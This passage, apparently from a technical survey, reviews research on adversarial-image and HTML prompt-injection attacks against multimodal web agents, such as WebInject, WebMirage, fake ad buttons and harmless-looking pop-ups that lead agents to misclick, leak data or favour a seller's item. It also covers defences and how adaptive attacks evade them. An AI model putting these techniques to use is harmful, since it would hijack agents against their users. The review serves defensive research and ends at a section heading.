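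A script puts the perturbation into the page by drawing the altered picture and laying the original links and buttons over it as a transparent layer, so the page still works. This leaves traces in the markup. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, lists both the raw HTML and the screenshot among the inputs that WebInject changes.

The tests used saved copies of real pages and 500 pages that GPT-4-Turbo wrote. The target was usually a click on a random point. The table shows success rates from the November 2025 version of *WebInject*. The pop-up column gives the best result from four attacks that used visible pop-ups containing instructions.

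| Model | Best pop-up attack | Perturbation computed on the screenshot, then placed in the page | WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 14.7% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 9.5% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 34.5% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |

With Phi-4, WebInject also made the agent type, scroll, drag or declare the task finished in at least 97% of cases.

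These results depend on how much the attacker knows. All five models are small, and the attack used their open weights. The researchers didn't test closed models. The formula allows for many requests at once, but the researchers describe each tested perturbation as specific to one page, one request and one action. Rewording the request lowered success only slightly, to between 87% and 96%, but the attacker still has to guess what the user will ask for.

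A page's owner who wants to misdirect a click can often do it more easily by placing a transparent link over a visible button, which requires no knowledge of the model. WebInject would be more useful for making the agent do something the visible page gives it no reason to do, such as typing a particular sentence.

### Why the screenshot attack scored zero

The table's middle column shows the results for the methods of two earlier studies, including Zhao and colleagues' study of GUI grounding. The researchers computed a perturbation on the screenshot and added it to the page's pixels. The attack failed on every model and every set of pages. They attribute this to the colour conversion, which the earlier methods ignore.

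The success measure probably contributed to the score of zero. The model had to output the target's exact coordinates, and on the default monitor the page covered 3840×1916 pixels, or about 7.4 million possible points. A click one pixel away counted as a failure, although on a real page it would normally hit the same button. A perturbation that moved every click to within ten pixels of the target, but never exactly onto it, would also have scored zero. The pop-up attacks only required a click on the pop-up's banner.

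Exact targets can be hard to hit even without a colour conversion. When Zhao and colleagues altered stored screenshots directly, one of their models clicked inside a small corner region only 0.4% of the time. But WebInject hit its exact point about 97% of the time, so a perturbation computed on a screenshot with the same settings would probably have worked on that screenshot. The comparison didn't test this, so it is unclear how much of the attack's effect was lost to the colour conversion.

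The conversion could well have done a lot of damage, since saving a screenshot as a JPEG, a change people would barely notice, was enough to ruin most of Ran and Zhao's perturbations. The zero is good evidence that precise control of a click didn't survive the move from screenshot to page, but it doesn't show that the agents clicked where they should have.

### Colour profiles in automated browsers

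Many web agents get their screenshots directly from the browser, through a tool such as Playwright, rather than by capturing a monitor, and often the server has no monitor attached. The colour conversion in WebInject may not apply to these agents.

A screenshot's colours can vary with the display's colour profile, and browser developers have had to correct for this in their own tests. Chromium's *color: Force an sRGB color space for browser tests*, a change to the code on which Chrome is based, makes tests ignore the monitor's profile and use sRGB, a standard colour space. In Mozilla's bug report *Perma TEST-UNEXPECTED-FAIL Firefox Browser Page ElementHandle.screenshot should take into account padding*, a developer forces Firefox's automated screenshots into sRGB for the same reason. Lightrun links to a complaint from a user of Puppeteer, a browser automation tool, whose screenshots varied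 in shade between setups.

Automated screenshots can therefore depend on a monitor's profile, but developers sometimes prevent this by fixing the colour space. An attacker could then compute a single perturbation for all agents with that setup, instead of one for each type of monitor. However, a perturbation tuned to an LG monitor might not work on these agents, and the published tests don't include that case.

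Resizing affects far more agents. Suppose a perturbation alternately raises and lowers pixels by 16 in a chessboard pattern. If the software halves the picture's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels, the changes cancel out. A perturbation that changes all the pixels within larger patches in the same direction would survive.

### One product photo among many

A seller on a shopping site controls their own photos, but not the page or other sellers' photos. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* presents WebMirage, an attack designed for someone in this position. It targets agents that receive a screenshot with a list of labelled elements and choose an element by its label.

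Suppose a shop shows four guitars, which the agent's software labels A to D, and the attacker is selling B. A perturbation that makes the model answer "click B" works until the shop reorders its results. If the attacker's guitar moves to position D and the model still answers "click B", the agent will buy someone else's guitar.

WebMirage handles this by rearranging the page while it computes the perturbation. The researchers first identify the positions that serve the same purpose and have similar sizes, such as the places in a grid of products. At each step, they put the attacker's photo in a random position, fill the others with photos of similar products, and rebuild the list of labels to match. They then adjust the perturbation so that the model becomes more likely to choose whichever label the attacker's photo now has. In symbols, they look for the δ that minimises the average of

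L(page(k, z, δ), yₖ)

over positions k and sets of neighbouring photos z. Here yₖ is the answer with the correct label for position k, and the loss L falls as the model becomes more likely to give that answer.

The agent's software discards most of the model's output, keeping only an element's label, the action and any text to type. In one example, it discards a description of the next step and a statement that the user wants a carpet, and keeps the element's label and the word "CLICK". The researchers analysed each agent's code to find which words reach the browser, and computed the perturbation for those words alone. This shortened the target from 88 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 9.5 on average and raised the attack's success rate from 70.4% to 91.9%.

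They tested two agents, SeeAct and WebVoyager, on 1,710 tasks at 13 public websites, with five open models. They also tested two versions of an agent on 540 tasks in VisualWebArena, a set of self-contained test websites. An attack counted as successful only if the browser clicked the attacker's item. Without an attack, the agent had completed every task correctly by choosing a different item, so each successful attack changed the agent's decision.

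WebMirage succeeded 85.4% to 96.2% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 16.6% to 18.4% for Chameleon, the best earlier method. These rates were measured on the same page arrangements used to compute the perturbations. The next table gives separate rates for those arrangements and new ones, averaged over the five models on public websites.

| Type of site | WebMirage, familiar arrangement | WebMirage, new arrangement | Chameleon, familiar arrangement | Chameleon, new arrangement |
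|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 94% | 91% | 18% | 6% |
| Accommodation | 94% | 91% | 19% | 9% |
| Tutoring | 91% | 88% | 18% | 8% |
| Home services | 74% | 68% | 10% | 3% |

WebMirage's success rate fell only a few points on new arrangements, which is the stronger result for a seller. In a harder test on retail pages, which moved the photo three places and changed its neighbours, it still succeeded 80% of the time.

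The comparison with Chameleon is less convincing. Chameleon's original target was a command to open a particular web address, which means the same thing on every page. The researchers replaced it with a click on one fixed label, which can refer to a different item after the page changes. Using the model's whole answer as the target can't explain most of the gap between Chameleon and WebMirage, although the researchers blame it for Chameleon's low success rates. WebMirage succeeded 63.5% to 74.5% of the time when they made it use the whole answer too.

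WebMirage succeeded 97% of the time when the photo covered 10% of the screenshot, but 63% of the time when it covered 2%. This may partly explain the poor results on home services sites, which often show small thumbnails. The perturbations remained fairly effective after image processing. Compressing the product photos as JPEGs lowered the average success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%, and blurring lowered it to 82.5%.

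For ethical reasons, the researchers never uploaded altered photos to a real site. They substituted them in their own browser, so the photos did not go through any cropping or compression that each site applies to uploads. The JPEG and blur tests only approximate that processing.

The attacker also needs the model's weights and the agent's code, and must know roughly how the site looks and what its visitors want, though not the exact request or page. Perturbations succeeded 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the original model, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models from other families, all of which were also open. A seller who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses would therefore succeed much less often than the headline figures suggest. The study didn't test agents that click on screen coordinates.

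To defend against their attack, the researchers also tried giving every item a random six-character label. On retail sites, this cut SeeAct's average attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the agent's accuracy on clean pages from 100% to 15.9%. The models could barely use the new labels, so the low attack rate is weak evidence that the defence would protect an agent that still worked.

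### Following an attack through an agent

An altered photo can reach a model by more than one route. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured several of these routes with 200 adversarial tasks in VisualWebArena, which has a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user who can add text to their own listing or change each colour value in one image by up to 16/256. The image covers less than 5% of the screenshot.

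In some tasks, the attacker tries to deceive the agent about a detail of an item, such as its colour or price. In others, the attacker tries to change what the agent does, such as making it leave a positive comment when the user asked for a negative one. A script checks the agent's final answer or the website's state to see whether the attacker achieved their goal. The agent starts on the page with the altered content, so the results don't account for the chance that it would never have visited that page.

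Many agents at the time used a second model, called a captioner, to describe each image. The captioner's weights were public, so Wu and colleagues could use projected gradient descent to alter an image until the captioner produced text of their choice. For example, the caption for a photo of a motorcycle could become an instruction to pick that motorcycle regardless of what the user wanted. This attack succeeded 67% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4V and 31% against one built on GPT-4o.

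For agents without an open captioner, the researchers used four CLIP image encoders as substitutes. They altered the photo to move its embedding towards one description, such as "a white cellphone", and away from another, such as "a black cellphone". The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| What the agent reads | What the attacker changes | Captions that serve the attacker | Attacker's goal reached |
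|---|---|---|---|
| Page text and screenshot | Text | – | 40% |
| Screenshot and captions from an open captioner | Image | 92% | 31% |
| Screenshot and GPT-4o's own captions | Image | 38% | 19% |
| Screenshot without captions | Image | – | 10% |

The captioner makes the attacker's job much easier because it receives each image separately. The image's position and neighbours on the page don't matter, and the attacker doesn't have to predict how the screenshot will look. In the last row, the same kind of image attack has to work from a small part of a large picture, and it succeeds a third as often as the attack on the captioner.

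In a simplified test with four images on a blank background, Wu and colleagues varied how much of the screenshot the altered image filled and whether accompanying text described the original image. The attack worked 55% of the time with a relatively large image and no text, but only 13% of the time with a small image and such text. Real product photos usually come with a title and description, so the second condition is closer to an ordinary online shop.

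In this attack, perturbations computed on a version of the image 180 pixels across worked about equally well at whatever size GPT-4V received the image. They also transferred better to GPT-4V than perturbations computed at higher resolutions. The researchers suggest that a higher resolution gives the search more ways to exploit quirks of the CLIP encoders that GPT-4V doesn't share.

To trace an attack from one component to the next, the researchers developed a method called Agent Robustness Evaluation. It represents the agent as a graph in which each arrow, or edge, carries information from one component to another. Each edge e has a weight

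λ(e) = average of AdvIn(c)

where c is what passes along the edge in a given run. AdvIn(c) is 1 if a later component that followed c perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise. In the second row of the table, the edge from the captioner to GPT-4o has a weight of 0.92 and the edge leaving GPT-4o has a weight of 0.31. GPT-4o therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that reached it through the captions.

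The weights depend only on earlier components, so researchers can reuse them when they change a later part of the agent. They also show where a defence might help. The captioner failed almost every time, but a tester who knew only the final figure of 31% might think it was fairly robust.

The method gave mixed results against agents that check their own work. One agent used a second model, an evaluator, to judge each attempt and trigger a retry if necessary. When the evaluator received a clean caption, the attack's success rate fell to 25%, from 31% without an evaluator. The evaluator wrongly accepted 18% of first attempts, and another 7% went wrong on the second try. When the evaluator received the attacker's caption too, the success rate rose to 36%.

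An agent that compared several actions before choosing one followed the same pattern, with 26% when the comparison used a clean caption and 38% when it didn't. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because they amount to about 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, but a checker that reads the attacker's content is not an independent check.

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4V and GPT-4o, and the success rates may be very different for current models. But the difference between sending an image separately and showing it in a screenshot doesn't depend on the model, and testers need to know which an agent uses.

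### Perturbations in an advertisement

An advertiser normally controls only the ad slot. *Magnetic Ads*, a student project by Navot at the University of Washington, tested whether an ordinary-looking ad could make a model mistakenly locate the page's buttons inside the ad.

Navot took screenshots that contained ads and changed only the ads' pixels. The target was YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector that Navot had trained on about 60 screenshots to find search bars and three kinds of shopping button on three websites. The attack used a false label that placed a button inside the ad, then changed the ad's pixels step by step to make the detector's output match that label. It succeeded for every type of element the detector was trained to find.

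With changes of up to about 10% of the brightness range, the attack took 50 rounds and less than a minute on a laptop, but it slightly distorted the ad. Limiting the changes to about 2% made them almost impossible to see, but the attack then needed about 600 rounds.

Navot reports that the altered ads also worked on other pages and in other positions, but gives no success rates. The ads stopped working if the device had a different resolution or if the model's software processed the image slightly differently. Navot considers this limitation acceptable because advertisers often know a visitor's device before they bid for the slot. But advertisers wouldn't learn from this how an agent's developer resizes screenshots, and an agent may run in a remote browser instead of on the user's device.

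The experiment also tested only the detector, so no agent had to choose between the false button in the ad and the real one elsewhere on the page. A small detector trained on 60 screenshots may be much easier to fool than a large model. The experiment shows that a perturbation inside an ad slot can fool this detector on a stored screenshot, but it does not show that advertisers could use one on live pages.

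Navot also made ads with visible fake buttons and showed them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo. For each model, it took fewer than five tries to make an ad that fooled the model three times out of three. But the models were asked where to click to get a deal, and an ad that offers a deal isn't an unreasonable answer.

### What an image attack has to allow for

The path from an attacker's image to the agent's action is

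action = T(f(r(C(P(v + δ)))))

Here v is the attacker's image, δ is the perturbation, P is the page that the browser builds around the image, C is the screenshot capture and r is the resizing. The model f gives an answer, and T is the agent's conversion of that answer into a browser action. Even a realisable perturbation fails if any of these steps removes its effect.

The table shows which steps each attack included while computing the perturbation.

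| Attack | Capture | Resizing | Page composition | Conversion into an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInject | Colour conversion for chosen monitors | Included | One known page | Exact wording of the action |
| WebMirage | No monitor-specific conversion | Included | Varying positions and neighbours | Based on the agent's code |
| CLIP attack on VisualWebArena | Ignored | Computed at low resolution | Ignored | Ignored |
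| Magnetic ads | Ignored | Ignored | One screenshot | No agent tested |

An owner can usually skip page composition because they decide what the page contains, although personalised content would make the page less predictable. A seller or advertiser can't skip it, and the website also processes their image before it appears in P, so the attack has to work despite that processing.

The last step matters for agents that click on coordinates as well as those that use labels. Suppose an agent's software shrinks a screenshot from 1920×1080 to 1456×819. To click halfway across the page, at pixel 960, the model must output 728, which the software scales back up to 960. If another developer's software shrinks the same screenshot to 1280×720, an output of 728 becomes a click at 1,092, which is 132 pixels to the right of the target. A perturbation that makes both models output 728 would therefore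 make the first agent click the target and the second miss it.

A visible fake button avoids most of these difficulties. It stays readable after a colour conversion or moderate resizing, and it moves with the rest of the page. If the model selects it, the agent works out the label or coordinates itself. The attacker needs neither the model's weights nor the agent's code, but people can see the button too.

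## Is a system that reads both markup and screenshot harder to fool?

An agent or detector that reads both the markup and the screenshot could check each against the other, looking for hidden instructions, which appear only in the markup, and words painted into photos, which appear only in the screenshot. Having a second source has already limited one attack, EIA. Its invisible fields couldn't steal a user's full request because SeeAct decided what to type from the screenshot alone.

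The screenshot and the accessibility tree aren't independent sources, because the browser makes both from the same DOM. Comparing them can only test whether they agree with each other. If an attacker adds a visible pop-up to the DOM, it appears in both, so the comparison finds no mismatch. *WAInjectBench* lists several published attacks that change the screenshot, the accessibility tree and the HTML together.

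A comparison can therefore expose an attack that makes the two sources disagree, but not one that puts the same falsehood in both.

### When the two sources disagree

A model that receives both sources doesn't necessarily compare them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, took 120 cases from saved web pages and changed one piece of text in the markup, leaving the screenshot alone. In one case, the screenshot showed a control labelled "Reservations", while the edited markup had "Budget Truck". The researchers first asked each model to read the label from the screenshot alone, then asked again with both sources. Their main measure is

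gap = (read correctly from the screenshot, but answered from the markup when given both) ÷ (read correctly from the screenshot)

All seven models read 85% to 93% of the labels correctly from the screenshot, but the gap was still 30% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 51% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for InternVL3-8B. Two people given the same material followed the false markup only 3% of the time.

The markup and screenshot can also disagree without an attacker. On live pages with clocks and price tickers, the DOM can be a few seconds older than the screenshot. Four open models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of 42 such cases.

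Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative cut its gap from 51% to 5%. But a similar instruction barely helped open models that had to act by choosing an element from a list. They followed the false text 92% to 97% of the time with the instruction and 93% to 98% without it. Two models that clicked on screen coordinates followed the false text at most 7% of the time.

An explicit check before each click worked better. The software cropped the screenshot around the chosen element and asked the model whether the crop showed the right target. If it didn't, the software looked for another element whose crop did. This cut the share of clicks that followed the false text to between 28% and 43%, and added about two queries per action. A simpler check that refused doubtful clicks prevented wrong clicks about as well, but it blocked 59% to 77% of the actions, so the tasks still failed.

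Both checks rely on the screenshot being right. That makes sense when the markup is out of date, but not when a seller has doctored a photo. In another test, the target was blurred and the markup was left truthful. The models could only guess from the picture, but with the markup they were right at least 95% of the time. Always trusting one source will therefore fail whenever only the other is accurate.

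Wu and colleagues had similar results in 2024 with their attack on image captions. Telling GPT-4o to prefer the image when it conflicted with the caption didn't help, while a separate consistency check cut the attack's success to almost zero. But the check relied on GPT-4o's reading of the image. An attacker who altered the image to mislead GPT-4o as well could still succeed up to 38% of the time, because the image and the caption would then appear to match.

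### One injection in both sources

Liu and colleagues studied an attacker that injects HTML that appears in both the markup and the screenshot, such as a box on a date-picking page with a date error message and a request for an email address. The agent and the attacker both ran on Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. The researchers used 125 tasks from MiniWob++, a collection of small test pages, and ran each condition 1,000 times.

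The attacker obtained private data in 35.7% of runs when both the screenshot and the accessibility tree contained the injection. When only the screenshot contained it, the rate was 34.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. A clean accessibility tree therefore gave the agent almost no protection. A clean screenshot helped more, but the attacker still succeeded in 24.1% of runs. If the agent had been checking one source against the other, it should have been much safer whenever only one contained the injection.

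Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training focuses on text and leaves models worse at spotting deception in pictures. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training. The suggestion also seems to conflict with the finding that models trust markup over pixels, although the two studies measured different things. One asked models to read a label, while the other tested whether a whole fake form could persuade an agent to give away data.

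Liu and colleagues gave the agent both the markup and the screenshot in every condition, so their experiment can't show whether reading both makes an agent safer than reading only one. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a small test of this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent read only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received screenshots. The test was too small to detect anything but a large benefit from adding screenshots, and it showed no sign of one.

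### Training an agent against its own attacks

An agent can't learn to spot a mismatch if the attack doesn't create one. Liu and colleagues instead trained an agent to stick to its task whatever else was on the page. Their method, Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training (DMAST), has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A smaller model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, learns from the 27B model's successful runs, both as agent and as attacker.
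2. **Guided reasoning.** The researchers take steps that the 27B model completed correctly on clean pages and inject an attack into each page. The correct action stays the same. A model that receives both versions of the page writes reasoning that leads to this action without mentioning the attack, and the 12B model learns from the result.
3. **Self-play.** The 12B model plays both sides. The agent's reward is +1 if it finishes the task without leaking data and −1 otherwise. The attacker's is +1 if data leaks and −1 otherwise.

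An agent that refuses to do anything also gets −1, so it can't do well just by being cautious. During self-play, the training software runs the same task several times and gives each run an advantage of

(r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where r is the run's reward and the other two figures come from the whole group. If one run in four succeeds, its advantage is about 1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful run more likely.

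The researchers tested the result on MiniWob++ tasks not used in training and on 100 harder tasks from VisualWebArena, with the 27B model as the attacker. "Leaks" is the share of runs in which the agent revealed private data, and "completed" is the share in which it finished the task safely.

| Version of the 12B agent | MiniWob++ leaks | MiniWob++ completed | VisualWebArena leaks | VisualWebArena completed |
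|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After guided reasoning | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After self-play | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Untrained, with a safety prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| After self-play, with a safety prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training roughly halved the leaks on VisualWebArena, and most of that improvement came from self-play. Task completion rose by less than the doubling described in the abstract. It rose by a factor of 1.8 on MiniWob++ and from 6.2% to 10.2% on VisualWebArena, and the second increase is small enough to be chance. The agent was under attack in all these runs, so they don't show how training affected it on clean pages.

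A safety prompt prevented more leaks than all three stages of training. Liu and colleagues object that the prompt made the agent too cautious to act, citing its 3.1% completion rate on VisualWebArena. But the difference from the untrained agent's 6.2% without the prompt could also be chance, and the prompt didn't reduce completion on MiniWob++. The stronger argument for training is that when both agents had the prompt, the trained one completed far more MiniWob++ tasks and leaked less.

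### A seller who changes both picture and text

A seller who doesn't control the page can also make the two sources agree. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who can edit only their own item's picture and description. The seller doesn't have the model's weights but knows what users ask for and can observe which item the agent picks.

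Cross-Modal Preference Steering (CPS) uses GPT-4.1 to make small changes to the description, test them on the agent and revise them. It also changes each colour value in the picture by at most 8/255, using 19 CLIP image encoders as substitutes for the agent's model. These changes move the picture's embedding towards that of a flattering phrase and away from that of a dismissive one.

In each trial, the agent had to choose one of eight items that all fitted a general request, such as "find a romantic movie". The researchers randomly picked which item to promote, so an agent with no preference would choose it 12.5% of the time. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

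| Model | Films, text only | Films, text and picture | Shopping, text only | Shopping, text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 59% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 53% | 56% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 26% | 32% | 33% | 41% |
| Pixtral Large | 38% | 40% | 17% | 21% |

Most of the combined attack's effect came from changing the text, although Jiang and colleagues present the combination as far more powerful than either change alone. Changing the picture as well added 0 to 8 percentage points, with an average of 3.5. None of these differences is negative, but most are too small to establish individually with 100 trials. A simpler published attack that only praised the item in its description reached 70% with GPT-4.1 on the shopping pages, almost the same as CPS.

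CPS was much harder to detect, however. When told that one of the eight items had been manipulated and asked which, GPT-4.1 found the item with simple praise 98% of the time, but the CPS item only 26% of the time. It found the CPS item 18.5% of the time when only the text was changed, so altering the picture as well made the attack slightly easier to notice.

Image perturbations had more effect when they matched something users often search for, such as a material or a brand. In a separate test with no changes to the text, such perturbations raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL chose the item from 6.5% to 25.3%, and GPT-4.1's rate from 11.8% to 18.8%.

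Comparing the picture with the text wouldn't expose this seller, because both present the same item favourably. The agent's text also came from OmniParser-V2, a program that finds and describes elements in a screenshot, so both of the agent's inputs came from the screenshot. The rewritten descriptions weren't allowed to contain false information, which makes them hard to distinguish from good advertising.

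### Checking a click against the DOM

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a cross-check in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their agent writes its whole plan before it receives any page content, so instructions on a page can't add new steps. But an attacker can still mislead the separate model that looks at the screen to find things the plan mentions, such as a cookie notice.

The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner. As a defence, a second model checked each proposed click against the DOM. In a static Google banner, the advertiser supplies only an image and a link, so the DOM still labelled the area "Advertisement" and the check blocked the click. In an HTML5 banner, the advertiser also supplies the markup, so the fake notice replaced the label and the check failed.

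The comparison was therefore useful only while the attacker couldn't write the markup that the defence relied on.

Foerster and colleagues also perturbed a banner's pixels so that the model clicked a different link on the page and gave a plausible reason for choosing it. The DOM check found nothing wrong because the link was real and the markup was accurate. A second model checked the screenshot and the answer, but that didn't stop the attack either. However, the attack used the first model's weights, and the paper illustrates it with one page and gives no success rate.

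### Detection from the screenshot alone

Some agents receive only screenshots, so a defence for them may have nothing else to analyse. SnapGuard, by Du and colleagues, runs two checks on each screenshot before the agent acts.

The visual check measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the picture. If g is the size of the brightness change at each pixel, the score is the variance of g:

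average of g² − (average of g)²

A busy page with photos, text and buttons scores higher than a plain page with one large box. SnapGuard flags any page that scores below 4,450. Two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672.

The other check looks for suspicious wording. Text-recognition software reads the screenshot twice, once as it is and once with the near-white pixels inverted. Suppose faint text has a brightness of 235 on a white background of 255. The inversion changes the background to 0 but leaves the text at 235, so the difference grows from 20 to 235. SnapGuard then searches the recognized text for links, requests to click, requests for passwords, and orders to ignore the user's task.

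Du and colleagues tested it on 948 harmless images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight kinds of attack. They compared it with GPT-4o prompted to look for injections.

| Images | Flagged by SnapGuard | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EIA | 80% | 80% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Posts by other users (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| VPI-Bench, browser-use agents | 82% | 89% |
| VPI-Bench, computer-use agents | 81% | 93% |
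| WebInject | 53% | 0% |
| VisualWebArena, altered images | 75% | 4% |
| VisualWebArena, screenshots | 13% | 0% |
| Harmless embedded images | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless screenshots | 14% | 0% |

SnapGuard's F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, is 0.75, while GPT-4o's is 0.71. SnapGuard takes 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, and doesn't need a graphics processor. Its higher score comes entirely from detecting the pixel perturbations. GPT-4o was at least as good at finding attacks that people could read, and it raised no false alarms.

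A 14% false-alarm rate on screenshots is a serious problem for an agent that takes many steps. If the errors were independent, an agent viewing ten harmless pages would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. SnapGuard also cannot detect a fully transparent field that leaves the screenshot unchanged, so the EIA samples behind the 80% result must have left some visible trace.

### Pop-ups with a harmless appearance

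SnapGuard is best at detecting attacks that display their instructions openly. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, around pop-ups that look ordinary but have a harmful destination in the HTML. They combined ten websites, six pop-ups and three harmful outcomes into 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents receive only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also receive a list of page elements that omits link addresses.

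Without a defence, the attacker's harmful action succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the computer-use agent and 89.3% with the browser-use agent, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B. The browser-use agent's extra list didn't make it much safer, though the comparison isn't clean because the pages also looked slightly different to the two agents.

The researchers then tested ten defences for computer-use agents and eleven for browser-use agents. In the adaptive attacks, a language model revised each pop-up's wording and background using feedback from the defence. Each percentage is the share of runs in which the harmful action succeeded.

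| Defence | What it reads | Browser-use: fixed attack | Browser-use: adapted | Computer-use: fixed attack | Computer-use: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, a trained detector (two sizes) | User's task, screenshot, HTML | 87–89% | 92–95% | 92% | 96% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 16% | 81% | 24% | 78% |
| Simple detectors (three for browser use, two for computer use) | Screenshot or page text | 89% | 94–96% | 92% | 96–97% |
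| DeAction, which checks each proposed action | User's task, history, screenshot, action | 70% | 74% | 61% | 88% |
| Three warning prompts | Whatever the agent reads | 89–94% | 95–97% | 97–99% | 99% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Whatever the agent reads | 91% | 95% | 37% | 70% |

The average attack success rate rose from about 81% to 92% for browser-use agents and from 78% to 92% for computer-use agents. Most defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so attackers had little to gain by adapting.

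Some of the increase probably came from the revised pop-ups being more persuasive to the agent, or easier for it to act on, rather than better at evading defences. The simple detectors never flagged the fixed pages, yet the success rate against them still rose by 4 to 7 points.

SnapGuard's good initial result was partly luck. Nearly all its alarms came from the visual check, and plain borders in the browser-use screenshots had pushed most pages below that check's threshold. Adapting the pages removed most of this protection.

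The same defences did far better against pop-ups from the earlier VPI-Bench, which stated their malicious purpose. WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction all cut attack success on these pop-ups to zero for browser-use agents.

Adapted pages that had reliably fooled Qwen3-VL-8B also fooled agents running Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B with the same defences. For browser-use agents, the attacks' average success rate was 84% on Gemma and 95% on Muse-Glimmer. For computer-use agents, it was 92% on Gemma and 84% on Muse-Glimmer. The rates on Gemma were usually about the same with the defences switched off, so the pages worked mainly because Gemma was vulnerable too. All three models are fairly small, and the study doesn't include the strongest commercial agents.

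### Why the screenshot can't settle it

Suppose a shop displays "Your session has expired" above a "Sign in" button. On page h, the button leads to the shop's own sign-in form, and on page h′ it leads to an attacker's copy. The screenshots are identical, so a detector V that reads only the screenshot must treat them alike:

V(S(h)) = V(S(h′))

The detector can block the false page only by blocking the genuine one as well, and a better model or more training can't change this.

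A screenshot-based defence may still catch an attack after the click, when the attacker's page appears. In the fixed attacks on computer-use agents, SnapGuard let 77% of the relevant runs reach that page but stopped all of them before the agent interacted with it. But if the button starts a download, the defence has no second page to examine.

A detector can read a page's HTML and still ignore where its buttons lead. Zhang and colleagues retrained the larger WARD detector on their attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell to zero. But when they replaced the pop-ups with legitimate notices, the detector flagged 39% of the notices for computer-use agents and 77% for browser-use agents. It had probably learned to recognise the pop-ups' design instead of checking where the buttons led.

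DeAction partly avoids the problem by checking whether an action serves the user's task. It can block the installation of a browser extension during a hotel search without knowing where the button leads. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, and a malicious sign-in request could pass the check because signing in can fit the user's task.

### What each defence has to read

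| What the defence checks | What it must read | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visible instructions | The screenshot | Instructions in labels or comments; harmful destinations |
| Hidden instructions | The full HTML or DOM, including attributes | Words that exist only in an image |
| Whether picture and markup agree | Both, captured at the same moment | A falsehood that appears in both |
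| Whether an action fits the task | The user's request, earlier steps and the proposed action | A harmful action that looks like part of the task |
| Where a click leads | The link or form destination just before the click, and any script that can change it | A harmful page at an address that looks trustworthy |

Simplifying the HTML can remove information a defence needs. The guard model in *WebAgentGuard* (2026) receives the user's request, a screenshot and HTML reduced to the tags that display text. This shortens the input, but if a filter kept a link's text and dropped its address, the guard could not tell the two sign-in buttons apart.

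A system that reads both can also be fooled if the page changes between the check and the click. In Xu's checkout test, a defence that read the DOM when the screenshot was taken would have approved a click whose effect changed before the agent made it. The safest place to check a destination is in the browser, after the click but before the browser sends the request.

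## How do tests made by editing markup differ from tests on stored screenshots?

Developers need to know how a model performs on changed pages, whether or not an attacker made the changes. A tester who has only a stored screenshot can alter its pixels, as in most attacks on GUI grounding models and the forged alerts of MMA-SafetyBench. A tester who has the page's markup can edit it and render the page again in a browser, so the new screenshot is one that a browser can produce. Changes made directly to pixels may not meet that condition, and WebInject found that the perturbations it computed on a screenshot stopped working once they were put in a page.

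### What an editable page adds

When a tester edits the markup, the browser rearranges the page by itself, and the tester's software can ask it for the target's new position. If h is the page's HTML, R the browser's rendering, e the target element, δ a change to the pixels and T an edit to the markup, the two kinds of test are

screenshot test: R(h) + δ, with the target at box(e, h)

page test: R(T(h)), with the target at box(e, T(h))

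The browser can also redraw the page at another zoom level. The disturbances in Wu and colleagues' *RealGUINoise* include smaller interface scales and a switch from portrait to landscape.

An archived page also stays the same between tests, while live sites change without warning. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks expired within a year. If a model does worse on a live site than it did a month ago, the tester can't easily tell which change to the site was responsible. With an archive, the tester can change one thing, such as the zoom or the text size, and keep everything else the same.

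### Broken pages and missing markup

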